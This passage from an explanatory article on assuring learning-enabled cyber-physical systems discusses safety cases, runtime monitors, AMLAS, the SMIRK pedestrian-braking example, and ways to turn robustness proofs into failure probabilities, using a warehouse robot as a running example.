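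A proof also needs a link to the rest of the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a contract for each learned component. The contract states the conditions the component needs, such as sensor quality and a maximum delay, and the requirements its output should then meet. When those conditions aren't met, the component should report "unknown" instead of a normal-looking answer. This would help the robot in thick dust, but not if no part of the system detected that an image was difficult.

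### What the published templates leave open

The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues has a structure that would suit the robot. One claim covers a sensor that uses machine learning, another covers the checks on it, and a third covers the recovery action. A side claim explains why the three together make the system safe. Their checks come in three kinds:

- An environment check looks for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as poor light.
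- A health check looks for signs that the network itself is struggling.
- A behaviour check looks for inputs or outputs outside permitted limits.

They advise against machine learning in the checks, because the checks need more assurance than the sensor does.

One possible health check makes small changes to the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, and measures how often the answer stays the same. According to the template, this check may miss an unfamiliar scene, because the network can give the same answer to many unfamiliar images. Like a robustness proof, the check could therefore support the mistaken 12-metre estimate.

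The template leaves the hardest work to its users, who have to show that the sensor and the checks do not share a cause of failure, and that the machine has a region of operation that is both safe and useful. It lists both oversensitive and insensitive checks as defeaters. It describes calculating overall confidence from separate doubts as a research topic, and in many cases calls for engineers to judge that confidence in words.

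AMLAS covers in more detail how developers build the network. Its six stages cover the network's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. Its requirements include detecting a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and making false detections in less than 1 per cent of frames.

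The 95 per cent figure could describe very different cars, depending on whether the network's errors cluster on the same signs. If errors were independent from one frame to the next, the network would miss a sign in ten successive frames about once in 10 trillion times. But if the requirement applies to all the frames together, a network could also meet it by missing 1 sign in 20 in every frame, and the car would drive through many junctions without stopping. The developers would need to specify how many frames of the same sign the network may miss in a row.

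AMLAS accepts formal proof as evidence, but also calls for a justification that the proved property expresses the safety requirement and an argument that the mathematical model represents the real network and its surroundings. In the stop-sign example, a tool proves that fog below a certain density does not change the network's classification of any image in the verification set. The proof does not cover other images or establish whether the simulated fog resembles fog on a road.

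The method assumes that other engineers have identified the right safety requirements for the whole system, and Paterson and colleagues say it must be combined with guidance on that task. They list three open questions: how to define precise measures for a network's safety requirements, how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

Borg and colleagues tested AMLAS on SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes a car for pedestrians, and published the software along with the complete safety case for its learned component. Paterson and colleagues value the work as an independent trial of their method. SMIRK runs in a simulator under deliberately simple conditions, so its safety case shows that developers can follow AMLAS from start to finish, but not that SMIRK would protect pedestrians on a real road.

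SMIRK's design also shows why a safety case should cover the whole machine. The car brakes only if a radar detects an object on a collision course and a camera network then recognises it as a pedestrian. This prevents unnecessary braking for other objects, but the radar cannot compensate when the network misses a pedestrian. A safety case for the network alone could meet all its requirements and still leave the car with only one effective layer.

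### From a robustness proof to a failure rate

Developers need a network's probability of failure to give it a numerical share of the risk reduction, and a proof does not supply that probability directly. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to get from a proof to a probability of failure.

The failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong, based on how often each input occurs in use. Suppose a verifier has defined regions around known examples and proved that the network gives the same answer throughout each region. If all those answers are correct, the network can fail only outside the regions. If the regions also contain 90 per cent of the inputs that occur in use, the failure probability is at most 10 per cent.

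The assessor then has to judge how likely this argument is to be sound. The verifier may have a bug, or a region may include inputs whose correct answer differs from the one at its centre. Call the bound on the failure probability ε and the assessor's confidence in it θ. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this judgement with n failure-free demands by assuming the least favourable case that is consistent with it. For a required failure probability r, which is higher than ε, that means the true value is either exactly ε or just above r. The confidence that the network meets the requirement is then at least

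θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ].

Suppose the proof supports a bound of 1 in 10,000 and the requirement is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident in the proof's argument needs about 830 failure-free demands to be 95 per cent confident that the requirement is met. An assessor who is 50 per cent confident in the argument needs about 3,270, which is more than the 3,000 needed without a proof. The proof's benefit therefore depends on how confident the assessor should be in its argument, and Zhao and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to judge that rigorously.

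The number of regions is also a problem. If each region spans one-fiftieth of the range of each input, 50 regions cover a single input and 2,500 cover two. With eight inputs, the verifier needs about 39 trillion regions, and a camera image has far more than eight inputs.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make the problem manageable by estimating reliability statistically instead of proving it. They use another network to compress each image from almost 200,000 numbers to 8, and estimate from the compressed images how often each kind occurs. They then sample some regions, estimate the share of wrong answers in each, and average these shares, giving more weight to common images. The result depends on the compression preserving the features that matter.

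Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. For the underwater vehicle, they traced how misclassifying an object could lead to an unsafe distance from a pipeline. They wanted to base the safety target on human divers' performance, but noted that statistics on it may not exist. On the wheeled robot, training on deliberately altered images made the network more robust but cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall. Developers who consider only robustness might therefore choose a less reliable network.

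Zhao and colleagues also sort a network's errors into those that better training could remove, those that a better network design could remove, and those that no classifier could avoid. The warehouse camera has errors of the last kind if some images of the technician contain too little information to distinguish him from the racking. More training would not help with these errors, but another type of sensor would. Zhao and colleagues regard dividing a system's target between channels that may fail together as an open problem, even with a good estimate for each channel.

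### Keeping the case valid

The robot's safety case needs regular checks on the claims that can go out of date. Each morning, a technician could measure the fully loaded robot's stopping distance from full speed, which should be 1.4 metres. The company could withdraw the robot from service if the distance reaches 1.6 metres. At that point the brakes will have lost about a sixth of their force, but the robot will still stop within the distance that the scanner allows. The technician could also test the scanner by putting a dummy leg in its field, and try every emergency stop button.

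The monitor's log can also help reveal a problem with an update. Suppose the monitor normally intervenes twice a month, but intervenes nine times in the month after an update. That many interventions would happen by chance in only about one month in 4,000, so the developers should investigate before they keep the new version. A log with few interventions is weaker evidence, because the monitor also did nothing on the day of the jammed pallet. The developers should therefore record every time the scanner detects something missing from the camera's estimate. Each detection may be a person the perception network missed, and it provides an image for the next round of tests.

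When such a record reveals a fault, the company has to decide whether to keep the robots running while it makes repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults substantially improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating meanwhile and some repairs are imperfect. They also note that civil aviation authorities sometimes ground a whole fleet. If a robot failed to detect a cardboard box, the company might reasonably wait until the next update to repair the fault, but failing to detect a technician would justify stopping the robots.

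The list of hazards can also become outdated. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. It could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the analysis. Logs of known failures might not have exposed this, because the diagnosis itself was right. For the warehouse, somebody should review the hazards whenever the layout, the loads or the way people work changes.

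After retraining, the developers have to verify the version that will run on the robot. Paterson and colleagues note that the software on a small onboard computer may store a network's weights less precisely than the training software does. A proof about the original weights does not automatically apply to the stored ones. Any threshold that a health check uses to recognise low confidence also needs recalibration. Operating hours logged with the old version do not automatically count as evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues describe how an operator can start with restrictions and relax them as confidence grows. The warehouse could run each new version at half speed at first.

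Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose that a self-parking car update part of its safety case while it runs (*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, 2025). Their system measures conditions such as fog, light and rain, and combines these measurements with evidence about the training data and the network to calculate how much confidence to place in the pedestrian detector at that moment. The car could then slow down or stop when that confidence fell.

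They also use simulated drives to refine the limits of the car's operating domain automatically, and one of the resulting rules looks wrong. It allows fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, but not when visibility is better. The rule may reflect a coincidence in the simulated drives. An engineer would need to check such rules before they were used to control when a car could drive.
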